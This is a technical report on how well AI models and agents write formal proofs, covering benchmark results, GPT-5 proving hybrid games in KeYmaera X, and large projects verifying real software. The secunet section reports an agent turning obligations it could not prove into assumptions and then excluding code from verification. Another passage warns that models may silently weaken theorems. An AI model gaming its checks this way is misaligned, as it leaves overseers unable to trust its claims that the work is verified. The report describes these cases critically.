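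How people divide a theory into lemmas affects the results. The Lean translation has 72 lemmas, while the Rocq version has 49 larger ones. Aria proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas, and took about a third less time per lemma in Lean. Kan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller lemmas, though the change of proof assistant may also have helped.

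Yao and colleagues tested automated provers on Vero, a benchmark of 43 tasks. Each task contains many connected proof obligations from one code repository, and the prover may have to invent helper lemmas that several obligations share. Ordinary coding agents solved at most three tasks. One such agent, using GPT-5.6 Terra, proved 85.3% of the individual verification conditions but solved only one task. Yao and colleagues' system, CoCo-Prover, which tracks how lemmas depend on one another and proposes new ones, solved up to 26.

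Part of the gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task had 50 lemmas and an agent had an independent 95% chance of proving each, it would complete the whole task only 8% of the time. The test also used cheaper models than Aria's and limited spending to $30 per problem, so stronger agents might do much better. Still, this test is closer than the Iris test to what an engineer faces at the start of a new project.

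Lemmas from a finished project are also known to be true. In a new project, people often discover mid-proof that the statement needs revision, as in the observation study in the first section. A test that uses only proved lemmas can't measure how well a machine would handle this.

Benchmarks with newly written specifications have a different problem, which is that the specifications may be wrong. CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean, requires a model to write a specification and a program and then prove both correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three code agents to audit CLEVER and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings. Where the reference specification was sound, the best agent wrote a program and proved it correct in 92.3% of cases.

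In the original 2025 evaluation of CLEVER, the systems tested completed the whole process for only one problem. Sosso and colleagues' agents completed up to 59 under the same criterion, and faulty references account for many of the remaining failures. Yao and colleagues report that CoCo-Prover proved programs correct for all 161 problems. If they used the specifications that Sosso and colleagues audited, about half of those proofs concern specifications that probably don't describe the intended program.

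Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. They discuss asking an agent to prove that the small programs developers already use for random testing never crash. This saves people from writing specifications, but each of these programs calls the code in one fixed order. Lim and colleagues propose replacements that allow calls in any order, and say that these are harder to prove. A prover's success rate therefore depends partly on how demanding a property its users choose.

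### Why proving 78% of lemmas need not save 78% of the hours

The system from He and colleagues proved 77.6% of seL4 theorems, but those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof. Their human proofs average about three lines, while those of the theorems the system failed to prove average 16 to 18. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

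Here is a hypothetical project with 100 lemmas. The hours are invented, but the 20% success rate for long proofs comes from He and colleagues.

| | Lemmas | Hours per lemma by hand | Total hours | Lemmas the machine proves | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proofs | 80 | 1 | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Long proofs | 20 | 10 | 200 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 100 | | 280 | 78 | 114 |

The machine proves 78% of the lemmas but saves only 41% of the hours. If proof writing takes 60% of the project's time, as it did for the Verus users in the first section, the machine saves 24% of the whole project's time. People would also spend some time on the machine's failures, for example finding out whether a lemma is hard to prove or false.

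He et al. estimate a much larger reduction, 79.8%, in the effort of writing proofs. They simulated an expert who writes the first part of a proof and lets the system finish it. If the system needed the first 30% of the human proof, for instance, they counted 70% of the effort for that theorem as saved. They averaged over all theorems, giving a one-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line one.

Their published figures show that 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points come from theorems the system proved without help, and the simulated collaboration added only 2.2. Even when it started from 90% of the human proof, the system completed only 86% of the theorems. The estimate therefore reflects little more than the success rate, and it did not involve timing anyone at work. In a preprint, He and colleagues put the saving at 71.1%, with the same 77.6% success rate.

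Aria's results largely remove the problem of long proofs, at least for libraries like Iris. In the hypothetical project, a prover that handled all 100 lemmas would save all 280 hours, provided that the 10 hours for each long lemma were spent entirely on writing its proof script. If an engineer spends six of those hours discovering that the lemma needs two helper lemmas and a stronger invariant, a test that gives the prover the helper lemmas and the invariant measures only the saving on the other four hours.

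## Tests of language models on cyber-physical systems

In the software tests, people had divided each theory into lemmas before the machine started. In one test on cyber-physical systems, the language model received only the final theorem. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. GPT-5 proved all five, and the first proof of each cost between $2 and $16. An expert had taken three days to prove one of them by hand. However, people wrote the models, and the problem statements revealed more of the proofs than the five-for-five result suggests.

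### Hybrid games

The car proof covers every choice its program allows. This suits a claim like "whatever happens, the car stops in time", but not one like "whatever the other drivers do, this car has some way to reach its exit safely", where the car makes some choices and an opponent makes others.

A hybrid game is a hybrid program in which each choice belongs to one of two players, called Angel and Demon. They usually represent the controller and its environment. A strategy that wins against an adversarial environment also works in one that is not adversarial, such as real weather and traffic.

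Differential game logic (dGL) extends dL to such games. In dGL, ⟨α⟩φ means that the controller can play α so that φ holds at the end, whatever the environment does. This is the same as dL's "after at least one run" when the controller makes every choice, and "after every run" when the environment does. The environment often decides how many rounds to play, so a controller that can always win can stay safe indefinitely.

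According to KeYmaera's *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, from each state one of the players has a winning strategy, but working out which player may take infinitely many steps. As with ordinary hybrid systems, somebody has to find an invariant.

### The proof loop

The system built by Kabra and colleagues works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the game and describes which player controls what, how the system can behave, and which quantities stay constant.
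2. It writes a tactic script, using this analysis and a guide to KeYmaera X's tactics.
3. KeYmaera X runs the script. If the proof is complete, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, GPT-5 summarises the plan, the goals still open, the mistakes so far and how to avoid them, and any approaches that have failed. It then returns to step 2 with the summary.

A failed attempt on a chemical reactor shows why the summary is useful. GPT-5 found a correct invariant, but its script contained a clerical error. KeYmaera X's tactics refer to assumptions by position in a list. The script split the first assumption, which put the pieces at positions 6 and 7, but the next command still tried to split the assumption at position 1. KeYmaera X returned a long error trace. The only information needed for the next attempt was that the invariant was correct and the position was wrong.

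### Five problems

| System | Goal | Controller's choices | Environment's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Keep both populations above a minimum | How many animals to add | Time between additions |
| Train | Stop before the end of the permitted track | Acceleration, air brakes | Time until the next decision, up to a limit |
| Chemical reactor | Keep the temperature below a limit | None | When the reaction is on, and for how long |
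| Nuclear plant coolant | Absorb enough heat by a deadline without using too much coolant | None (a fixed rule sets the flow) | Time until the rule applies again, up to a limit |
| Two linked oscillators | Keep the sum of their positions below a limit | Starting positions and speeds | How long they run |

All five systems can run for an unlimited time. Their parameters are symbols rather than numbers, so one proof covers trains with any braking rate.

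For each problem, Kabra and colleagues ran the loop four times in parallel and stopped when one run succeeded or when the four runs' calls to GPT-5 had cost $12 in total. They then repeated this with four new runs. The last column gives the results of a separate test, described below, in which GPT-5 had to construct a controller.

| System | Proof, first four runs | Proof, second four runs | Proved without summaries? | Controller |
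|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Failed at $12.00 | $3.60, 28 min | No | $2.80, 24 min |
| Train | $7.00, 44 min | $5.20, 31 min | No | $5.50, 41 min |
| Reactor | $2.00, 17 min | $3.70, 32 min | Yes | $0.70, 7 min |
| Coolant | $6.90, 47 min | $5.80, 40 min | No | Failed at $10.00 |
| Oscillators | $3.30, 27 min | $5.50, 41 min | Yes | $0.70, 6 min |

Nine of the ten sets of runs produced a proof, so the result does not depend on one lucky attempt per problem. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of the five problems.

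In the version without summaries, GPT-5 received every earlier script and its full output, and it solved only two problems. Kabra and colleagues attribute the difference to long prompts with little useful information. The error traces make this explanation plausible, but the comparison covers just three problems.

The coolant system is the one that took an expert three days. The first four runs appear to have done the same job in 47 minutes for $6.90. But Kabra and colleagues call the three-day figure anecdotal and don't say whether it includes working out the system's starting conditions, which GPT-5 received as part of the problem.

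### The predator-prey proof

A forest department has to keep x prey and y predators above the minimums x_min and y_min. In each round it may add animals, after which the populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations:

```
( x_add := * ; ?x_add ≥ 0 ;
  y_add := * ; ?y_add ≥ 0 ;
  x := x + x_add ; y := y + y_add ;
  {x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy} )
```

Here `x_add := *` lets the department pick any number, and the test after it rules out negative ones. The environment controls how long the equations run and how many rounds there are, because the department's funding is unpredictable.

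Left alone, the populations rise and fall in cycles. The department can avoid having to predict these cycles by bringing the populations to a point where they stop changing. The equations factor into

x′ = x(a − by) and y′ = y(dx − g),

so both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b.

For example, let a = 1, b = 0.1, d = 0.02 and g = 0.4, which puts the equilibrium at 20 prey and 10 predators. Suppose there are 15 prey and 8 predators, and the minimums are 12 and 8. If the department does nothing, the predators start to decline at a rate of 0.8 and fall below their minimum at once. If it adds 5 prey and 2 predators, neither population changes again, however long the environment waits.

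This strategy works if the equilibrium is at or above both minimums and neither population starts above its equilibrium value, since the department can't remove animals. The invariant is therefore

x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d and y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b,

plus the facts that a, b, d and g are positive and that the equilibrium meets the minimums. From any such state, the department can bring the populations up to the equilibrium. They stay there until the next round, and the equilibrium itself satisfies the invariant.

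The proof still has to establish that populations at the equilibrium stay there. The usual rule for differential invariants can't prove this directly, because the derivative of dx − g is dx(a − by), which is zero at the equilibrium but not in general.

Assuming that the populations are at the equilibrium while calculating the derivative can lead us to "prove" false statements. For example, suppose x starts at 0 and x′ = 1. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is zero whenever x² is zero, so we could "prove" that x stays at 0 forever.

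The differential radical invariant rule (dRI) solves this problem by checking further derivatives at the starting state. For x², the second derivative is 2, so the rule rejects the false proof. For the prey, let h = dx − g. Then

h′ = dx(a − by)

h″ = (a − by)h′ − bdxy·h.

At the equilibrium, h and h′ are both zero. The second derivative is a combination of h and h′, so it and every later derivative are also zero. Checking h and h′ is therefore enough for the rule to prove that h stays zero. The same argument applies to the predators.

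GPT-5's script for the whole proof has 49 lines. These are the important ones, with the invariant shortened:

```
loop("x>=xmin & y>=ymin & x<=g/d & ...", 1)
existsR(1, "g/d - x")
existsR(1, "a/b - y")
dC("x=g/d & y=a/b", 1)
dRI(1)
```

The first line gives the invariant. The two `existsR` lines give the number of prey and predators to add. The `dC` line introduces the claim that the populations stay at the equilibrium, and `dRI` proves it. Most of the other lines split the proof into cases, print its progress, pass arithmetic to the solver Z3, or work around a bug in KeYmaera X.

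The main insight is to bring the populations to the equilibrium and keep them there. GPT-5 supplied it in the two `existsR` lines. GPT-5 also had to choose the rule dRI, and Kabra and colleagues say choosing the right rule has traditionally taken an expert. The guide in the prompt doesn't describe dRI, so GPT-5 presumably learned it in training.

Kabra and colleagues point out that tools in a 2025 competition tried to predict a Lotka–Volterra system for only 3.64 units of time, whereas this proof covers unlimited time. However, the tasks are very different, because the competition tools had to track changing populations, while the proof works by ensuring that the populations don't change.

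### How much the problem statements gave away

An invariant must hold at the start, so every condition in the predator-prey invariant had to follow from the problem's starting assumptions. Those assumptions included x ≤ g/d and y ≤ a/b, which make the equilibrium easy to identify. The guide also advised GPT-5 to try the starting assumptions as the invariant first.

Other problems contained similar help. In the reactor, two substances A and B react and produce heat. The quantity k_A·Temp + k_T·A stays constant, because the temperature rises in proportion to the amount of A used up. If this quantity starts at or below k_A·T_max, the temperature can never exceed T_max. That condition was already in the starting assumptions for the case in which A runs out first, along with a matching one for B. The train's assumptions included

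e − position − speed²/2b₀ > 0,

where e is the end of the permitted track and b₀ is the normal braking rate. This is the stopping-distance invariant from the car proof, and a train that always brakes at b₀ preserves it, because friction only helps.

The oscillator problem, at least as the paper states it, can be solved easily by having the controller set both positions and both speeds to zero. All the derivatives are then zero, so the oscillators never move. Kabra and colleagues describe the choice of starting values as delicate, which is true of most choices but not this one.

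GPT-5 still had to identify the relevant facts and turn them into complete proofs, which KeYmaera X's automation could not do. But the proof test is weaker evidence of GPT-5's ability to find loop invariants than its score of five out of five suggests.

### Constructing a controller

A proof that the department can win does not by itself give it a policy to follow. In a second test, GPT-5 had to produce a verified control envelope like the car's. The first test had supplied helpful starting conditions and left GPT-5 to find the strategy. This time, Kabra and colleagues removed those conditions for GPT-5 to find, but described the strategy they wanted in a sentence. For the predator-prey problem, the instruction was to bring the system to its equilibrium as soon as possible.

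The method works backwards through the game. At each step, it determines what condition must hold beforehand so that the controller can still win. For an assignment, a program can calculate this condition by substitution. For loops, differential equations and free choices, GPT-5 proposes a condition, and Z3 or KeYmaera X's automation checks it. If the check fails, GPT-5 can try to prove the proposed condition with the full proof loop or go back and change an earlier one.

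For the forest, the method found that the department must choose x_add and y_add so that x + x_add = g/d and y + y_add = a/b. It also recovered the four conditions needed at the start: x ≤ g/d, y ≤ a/b, g/d ≥ x_min and a/b ≥ y_min.

One logged attempt at this problem failed because GPT-5 swapped the players' roles, treating the environment as the player that added animals and the department as the one that decided how long the equations ran. Its plan was to stop the equations immediately every time, so that the populations could never fall. The automatic check used the actual game rather than GPT-5's description, so it rejected the resulting condition. The check could not have caught the same mistake if a person had made it while writing the game.

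GPT-5 constructed controllers for four of the five problems, with four runs and $10 for each. An earlier synthesis tool solved none. When Kabra and colleagues used a fixed retry policy instead of letting GPT-5 choose how to recover from a failed check, the system solved only two. Without the initial analysis and planning, it produced verified results for three, but one did not follow the requested strategy.

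The only failure was on the coolant system. Its starting condition is a long formula that depends on how much coolant and time remain and on how the temperature difference will develop. GPT-5 could prove the system safe when given this formula, but did not find the formula within the budget. This suggests that finding the right conditions was harder than the proof, although it is only one case and the budget was smaller than in the proof test.

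### What five problems can show

Kabra and colleagues, who include developers of KeYmaera X, chose the five problems themselves. They say nothing in the system is specific to one problem, but they did not test it on a separate set of problems after building it. The sample is also small. If the system could solve only 55% of such problems, it would still have about a 5% chance of solving all five in a random sample.

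Few KeYmaera X proofs are available online, so GPT-5 is less likely to have memorised the answers, although four of the problems are variations on published work. For the same reason, GPT-5 depended heavily on the guide, which contains a good deal of expert knowledge, including advice on which rule suits which kind of equation and how to get around known bugs. Writing the guide took human effort, but people only have to do this once.

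The results may already be out of date. GPT-5 is a generation older than some of the models in the software tests, such as GPT-6 Sol, so a current model might do better. Conventional automation has also improved. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that KeYmaera X now proves 85 of the competition's 141 nonlinear problems automatically, up from 59 a year earlier. It still proves five of the eight larger case studies. No system based on a language model took part, and the report mentions the method of Kabra and colleagues only as a direction for future work. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

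### Can a language model write the physical model?

In all five problems, people had translated the physical system into a game before GPT-5 started. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of whether language models can do this translation too. The researchers took 20 difficult problems about motion from undergraduate physics courses and asked three OpenAI models to write each one in dGL. If KeYmaera X's parser rejected the syntax, the model had up to three chances to fix it.

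Judging the results was difficult because the same motion can be modelled in many ways. The researchers therefore used the textbook answers. In one problem, an object covers half its distance at speed v₀. It covers the rest at speed v₁ for half the remaining time and v₂ for the other half. Its average speed is

v_avg = 2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂).

With speeds of 30, 10 and 20 m/s, for example, the average is 20 m/s. The formal version adds a second object that travels at v_avg throughout, and the controller wins if both objects end up in the same place. A program then works backwards through the game to find when the controller can win. If the formal version is right, the controller should be able to win exactly when v_avg has the textbook value. A second check requires the game to change at least a set number of variables, so that a language model can't pass by writing the answer as the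 winning condition and leaving out the motion.

Small errors can ruin such a model. One version of this problem defines "half the distance" as whatever distance the object covers in the first phase. The controller can then run every phase for zero seconds. Neither object moves, so they end up in the same place and the controller wins with any value of v_avg. After the researchers fixed this, the model still didn't match the textbook, because the textbook formula relies on unstated assumptions that the distance is not zero and that v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive.

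Each language model had five attempts at each problem, and the best one counted:

| Language model | Problems solved, with worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% |
| o3 | 70% |

Without the worked examples, GPT-4o solved none of the problems. No model solved the remaining six problems, which involve optimisation, square roots in the differential equations, or other complicated motion. The best attempts at these six might have been correct, but the checking program could not handle them, so o3's true success rate could be higher than 70%.

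An engineer would probably do worse in practice than this score suggests. The researchers could pick the best of five attempts because they had the answers. An engineer modelling a new train has no textbook solution and would have to decide which of the five models, if any, is right. Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with measurements from test runs. This would catch many errors, but only in situations that the test runs cover.

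The problems are also simpler than most control systems. Most have no loops, and their equations have polynomial solutions. Nobody seems to have tested the whole chain, from a description in ordinary language to a verified controller, on a system like the coolant plant. Results from other areas of physics also suggest caution. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) had language models translate statements from 200 university physics problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, into Lean. They documented several ways the translations changed the meaning.

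### Proofs about timing

The car proof assumes that the controller makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Engineers use schedulability analysis to check whether the car's computer can keep to that schedule while running its other tasks. Researchers have traditionally proved the theorems behind this analysis on paper, and have later found errors in several of them. Prosa, a Rocq library, contains machine-checked versions of some of these theorems. Two groups have recently tried to use language models to extend it.

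Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) say in *ProsaBuddy* that proving the lemmas from one scheduling paper in Prosa can take several weeks, even for people with moderate experience of it. Their system gives a lemma to a main agent, which divides it into smaller goals and passes these to other agents. If an agent fails to prove its goal, the main agent keeps the goals already proved and divides the failed one differently. On 24 lemmas that are not in Prosa, the system did significantly better than a general coding agent and existing Rocq provers. Some of the proofs needed hundreds of tactics.

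A person had already stated each of these lemmas in Rocq, along with definitions and assumptions that often run to several hundred lines. In *PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026), the language model has a harder task because it starts from a published paper and has to write the definitions, statements and proofs. Simply asking leading models to do this did not work reliably. A system that outlined the paper's argument, looked up relevant parts of Prosa, and then wrote the Rocq code succeeded 44.7% of the time.

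A researcher can give Liu and colleagues' system hints about how a proof should go, and the system fills in the details. Liu and colleagues do not present it as a replacement for researchers or claim that it can prove such lemmas entirely on its own.

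## Reports from whole projects proved by AI agents

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs that 239 test programs, built from 123 open-source libraries, cannot crash on any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, about 180 million lines of Rocq, in a project that took a few weeks. In the tests described earlier in this report, people had usually written the statement to be proved, and often the helper lemmas too. In whole projects, agents have to find lemmas and invariants themselves, and sometimes write the specification, so reports from these projects cover work that the tests leave out. However, few of these reports say how many hours people spent. One estimates that agents cut human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, based on a single comparison.

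### From fuzz tests to theorems

The libraries all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Somebody first has to write a small program that passes the inputs to the library, which typically looks something like this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
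  parse(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer fills `data` with bytes, calls the function, and repeats. It may do this billions of times, but there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB. Claude had to prove a statement about all of them:

for every input s under 64 MB, the compiled program, run on s, exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as reading past the end of an array) and failed assertions. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

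Assertions can make the theorem much stronger. If a test compresses the input, decompresses the result, and asserts that the output equals the original, the theorem also guarantees that the library loses no data. Without an assertion, a parser that returned nonsense for every file would satisfy the theorem as long as it never crashed.

Reusing tests also saved people from writing 239 specifications, which is a large part of why the project could cover so many libraries. Theorem had used a similar idea in *lf-lean*, an earlier project that translated Rocq code into Lean. People wrote a generator once, and it produced a specification for every translation task. Theorem claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification for that project. A theorem taken from a fuzz test also has the limit Lim and colleagues noted, because it covers only the functions its test calls, in one fixed order.

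### What Claude found and what the theorems leave out

As in the division example in the first section, a proof that gets stuck can point to a bug. If a program copies n bytes into a 256-byte buffer and nothing earlier limits n, the proof gets stuck at showing that n ≤ 256, and an input with n = 257 overwrites the byte after the buffer.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These bugs are good evidence that the theorems are not trivial, since a statement that was true of every program would not have exposed any.

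When Claude had to patch a library before proving it, the theorem covers only the patched version, so users of the old version get no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove. Few projects publish their failures this way, and the specifications give other groups a set of hard problems to work on.

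The model covers only a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor, with all its library code built into one file. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks left out. The proofs do not cover versions for x86 and ARM, the processors in most laptops and phones, but they are good evidence about those versions because a missing check in C code usually affects every type of processor.

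In two cases, the project proved more than that the code doesn't crash. Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The description's match to CPython was tested but not proved. The team ran about 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. OpenNET describes all of the roughly 850 disagreements as known edge cases.

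Anthropic has not made it easy to tell how much human work went into its 239 proofs about existing software. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) has 15 authors. If all of them had worked on it full time for four weeks, that would be 60 person-weeks, or a little over a person-year. The true figure could be much lower, since some may have contributed only briefly, or higher if it included work on earlier tools. Even a few person-years would be very little for that many proofs, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4 and its tools.

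### Why the number of proof lines is so large

The proof for cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, has roughly 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 20 for seL4. This 80-fold difference does not measure how the two proofs compare in labor or in the thoroughness of their guarantees.

One reason is that the original seL4 proof is about C code and assumes that the compiler translates it correctly, while the cJSON proof is about the compiled program, which also contains start-up code and parts of the standard C library. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. One line of C can become several instructions, and many of the instructions do not come from the library's own code.

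The properties proved also differ, and a ratio of proof to code ignores the strength of the guarantee, as Heiser's sorting example showed. A typical fuzz-test theorem shows only that a program doesn't crash.

The lines also do not represent the same amount of work. seL4's engineers each produced about 300 lines of finished proof a week. At that rate, 180 million lines would take about 13,000 person-years, but no human team would write such a proof instruction by instruction. They would prove general lemmas about the C code and use an existing proof about the compiler. A language model has less need to keep a proof short, so it can write a much longer one if each step is easy. The extra lines take more computer time to generate and check.

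### Extending the method to x86

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a similar proof for x86. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the project began in mid-September and combined AI models with "expert human guidance".

The change of processor makes the work considerably harder, and so does glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Its code is much more elaborate than that of musl, the library in Anthropic's RISC-V programs. Leip gives the example of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions with four jumps. The version glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, and a program calls it before its own code begins. During start-up, a plain C program with glibc on x86 runs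 about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V.

Zellic and V12 built a model of x86 programs in Lean and proved a security property of a complete program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. Under the theorem, every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before that, such as what it can print. The proof's assumptions include a particular processor model and Linux never refusing a request for memory.

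Zellic and V12 covered far fewer programs than Anthropic and Theorem, but on the kind of system where people run them. Their proof suggests that the RISC-V method could carry over to such systems, and Leip says the aim is to scale it up. It is not yet known whether the cost per program would be similar.

### Slower than by hand in 2025

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), published only a year earlier by the verification company Galois, gives a very different picture of what agents could do. A Galois researcher tried to formalise a 2009 paper of their own in Lean with Claude Code. That paper presents a logic for proving that concurrent programs respect permissions.

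Claude wrote a plan from the text of the paper, and the researcher directed it through the steps but wrote almost no Lean. By the time of the report, about half the plan was complete, and the code ran to 2,535 lines, of which about 1,232 were proofs. Claude sometimes finished a large task on the first attempt but more often needed several rounds of help. Each request took 5–10 minutes.

The worst errors were conceptual ones that Lean accepted. Claude would misunderstand a definition, write the misunderstanding into its comments, and later treat those comments as correct. The researcher then had to find the mistake and undo everything that depended on it. These errors were rare, but they took so much time to fix that the researcher thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

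The researcher also trusted the result less than an expert's work. Lean had checked the theorems, but much of the code was definitions, and only a careful audit could show that they matched the paper.

### A compiler proof in four days

In February 2026, Zoe Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to prove part of a compiler correct. Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the project. The compiler is CertiRocq, and the part in question rewrites programs into a form in which every intermediate result has a name. For example, it would turn

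f(g(x)) + 1

into

let a = g(x) in let b = f(a) in b + 1.

The theorem is that this change preserves what the program does. The proof has to cover every program in the language, including programs that pass functions to one another, so the theorem is less obvious than one small example may suggest.

Paraskevopoulou had once tried to write this proof by hand but gave up because it would take too long. Claude's first prompt was to look at an existing proof about a related transformation and apply the same technique. Claude then planned the proof, stated helper lemmas, ran Rocq and corrected its errors, sometimes for many hours without supervision. Paraskevopoulou chose what it should work on next and, in a few places where it got stuck, worked out the argument and explained it in English, but Claude wrote all the proof code.

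The AI-written code came to about 7,800 lines and took roughly four days. A later conference paper by Paraskevopoulou gives 94.5 hours and about 6,000 lines of proof. The line counts may differ because the paper counts different parts of the code. The related human proof had 4,200 lines and took experts several months.

This is one of the closest comparisons available, because both proofs are about the same compiler and use the same technique. But Claude could copy the technique that the human team had to work out, which explains part of the difference between months and days. A fairer comparison would be with the time an expert would need to adapt the old proof by hand. That would presumably take less than several months, though Paraskevopoulou's abandoned attempt suggests it would not be quick.

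The 94.5 hours also don't measure human work. Claude worked through the night, so Paraskevopoulou may have spent much less time on the project.

Agents have since done well without such a close template. Over a weekend, Paraskevopoulou had a language model formalise a 45-page handwritten proof about a verification language for smart contracts. The model produced about 4,400 lines and found a small, fixable error in the original. The same blog post mentions a 39,000-line Lean proof about the programming language Move. Ilya Sergey reports completing that proof with AI assistants in less than a month. A proof of that length would take nearly three person-years at seL4's rate, which may not apply to this kind of proof.

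Later extensions of the compiler proof involved more "frustration and limitations". Paraskevopoulou asked for a stronger theorem, which also covers programs that never finish, and for a version for a more complex language. The language model managed both. Paraskevopoulou also warns that language models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

At the same conference, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) described, in *Proofs Promptly*, other kinds of proof work done with agents at Microsoft Research. The agents built verified data structures, moved old proofs to new frameworks, and translated ordinary code into a formal language while working out its specification. The expert described the problem in English, reviewed the specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant.

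Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that agents are now useful in practice for such work, but they call their account anecdotal. Under their division of labour, people still do some of the hardest tasks listed in the first section. Reviewing the specification is especially important when an agent derives it from existing code, because a specification that faithfully describes a bug will be easy to satisfy.

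### Sixteen hours of supervision

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), a report from the German security company secunet, gives the most specific figures for human time. Agents wrote security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, along with annotations for SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove. Like Dafny, GNATprove passes its proof obligations to SMT solvers. The agents wrote proofs in Isabelle for a few obligations that the solvers could not handle.

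The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations. It includes encryption algorithms, software for secure network connections and a messaging client. People wrote the code for one module, a hash map, which accounts for 5,039 of the obligations. The supervisor gave general directions, chose between alternatives and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

For three modules, supervision took about 16 hours in total and the model cost €150. Two implement ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers, and the third handles SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. At any professional wage, the 16 hours would cost more than the model.

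The estimate of a 20- to 40-fold saving comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable implementation and proof. The agent needed about six hours of supervision, which gives

240 / 6 = 40.

Counting time spent on review and on the agent's written instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", and an experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks. But the human and machine versions had similar guarantees, unlike those in most comparisons.

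Those guarantees are mostly modest. For FrodoKEM, GNATprove showed that the program has no run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their type, but not that it encrypts correctly. Only a few modules, including the hash functions, AES and the key-exchange method X25519, have proofs that they compute the right result, and none of the network protocols do.

Several problems got past the prover:

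| Problem | Why GNATprove accepted it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM encoded two bits at a time for every key size, which is right only for the smallest | The obligations covered run-time errors, not the encoding | Official test values for larger keys |
| SSH combined the ingredients of its session keys in the wrong order | Nobody had specified the order | An attempt to communicate with OpenSSH |
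| The agent turned obligations it could not prove into assumptions | GNATprove accepts declared assumptions | Human review |

The SSH mistake was easy to miss. The standard derives each key from a shared secret K, a hash H, a letter X and a session identifier, in that order. The agent put X before H. The opening exchange still worked because it depends only on H, but OpenSSH could not decrypt the first encrypted message. If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both could have contained the same mistake and still communicated.

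After a reviewer caught the false assumptions in ML-KEM, the agent's instructions forbade them. The agent then began excluding code from verification, which has a similar effect. Automatically banning exclusions was impractical because some code, such as the part that communicates with the operating system, has to be excluded. The supervisor therefore spent some time checking whether the agent had done the task honestly.

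Secunet also ran 1,600 tests and checked whether the encryption code's running time leaks secrets, which the proofs do not cover. A project plan based on the 20- to 40-fold estimate would need to add time for these checks, unless the hours for review already include it.

### One person, from compiler to chip

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a more ambitious project by one person. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey directed five AI agents that built a compiler, software that runs several tasks at once, and a small processor. The agents started with an empty project and Lean's public mathematics library, and ran on consumer subscriptions. Hickey then submitted the processor for manufacture through Tiny Tapeout, which puts many people's designs on shared chips.

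Hickey wrote objectives, made design decisions and read the theorems, often in a simplified form, but no human reviewed the proofs. For each specification S, an agent could also state a simpler claim S′ and prove S ⇒ S′. For example, if S requires a function to sort every list, S′ might be that the function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. S′ can omit something important, but it cannot be stronger than S.

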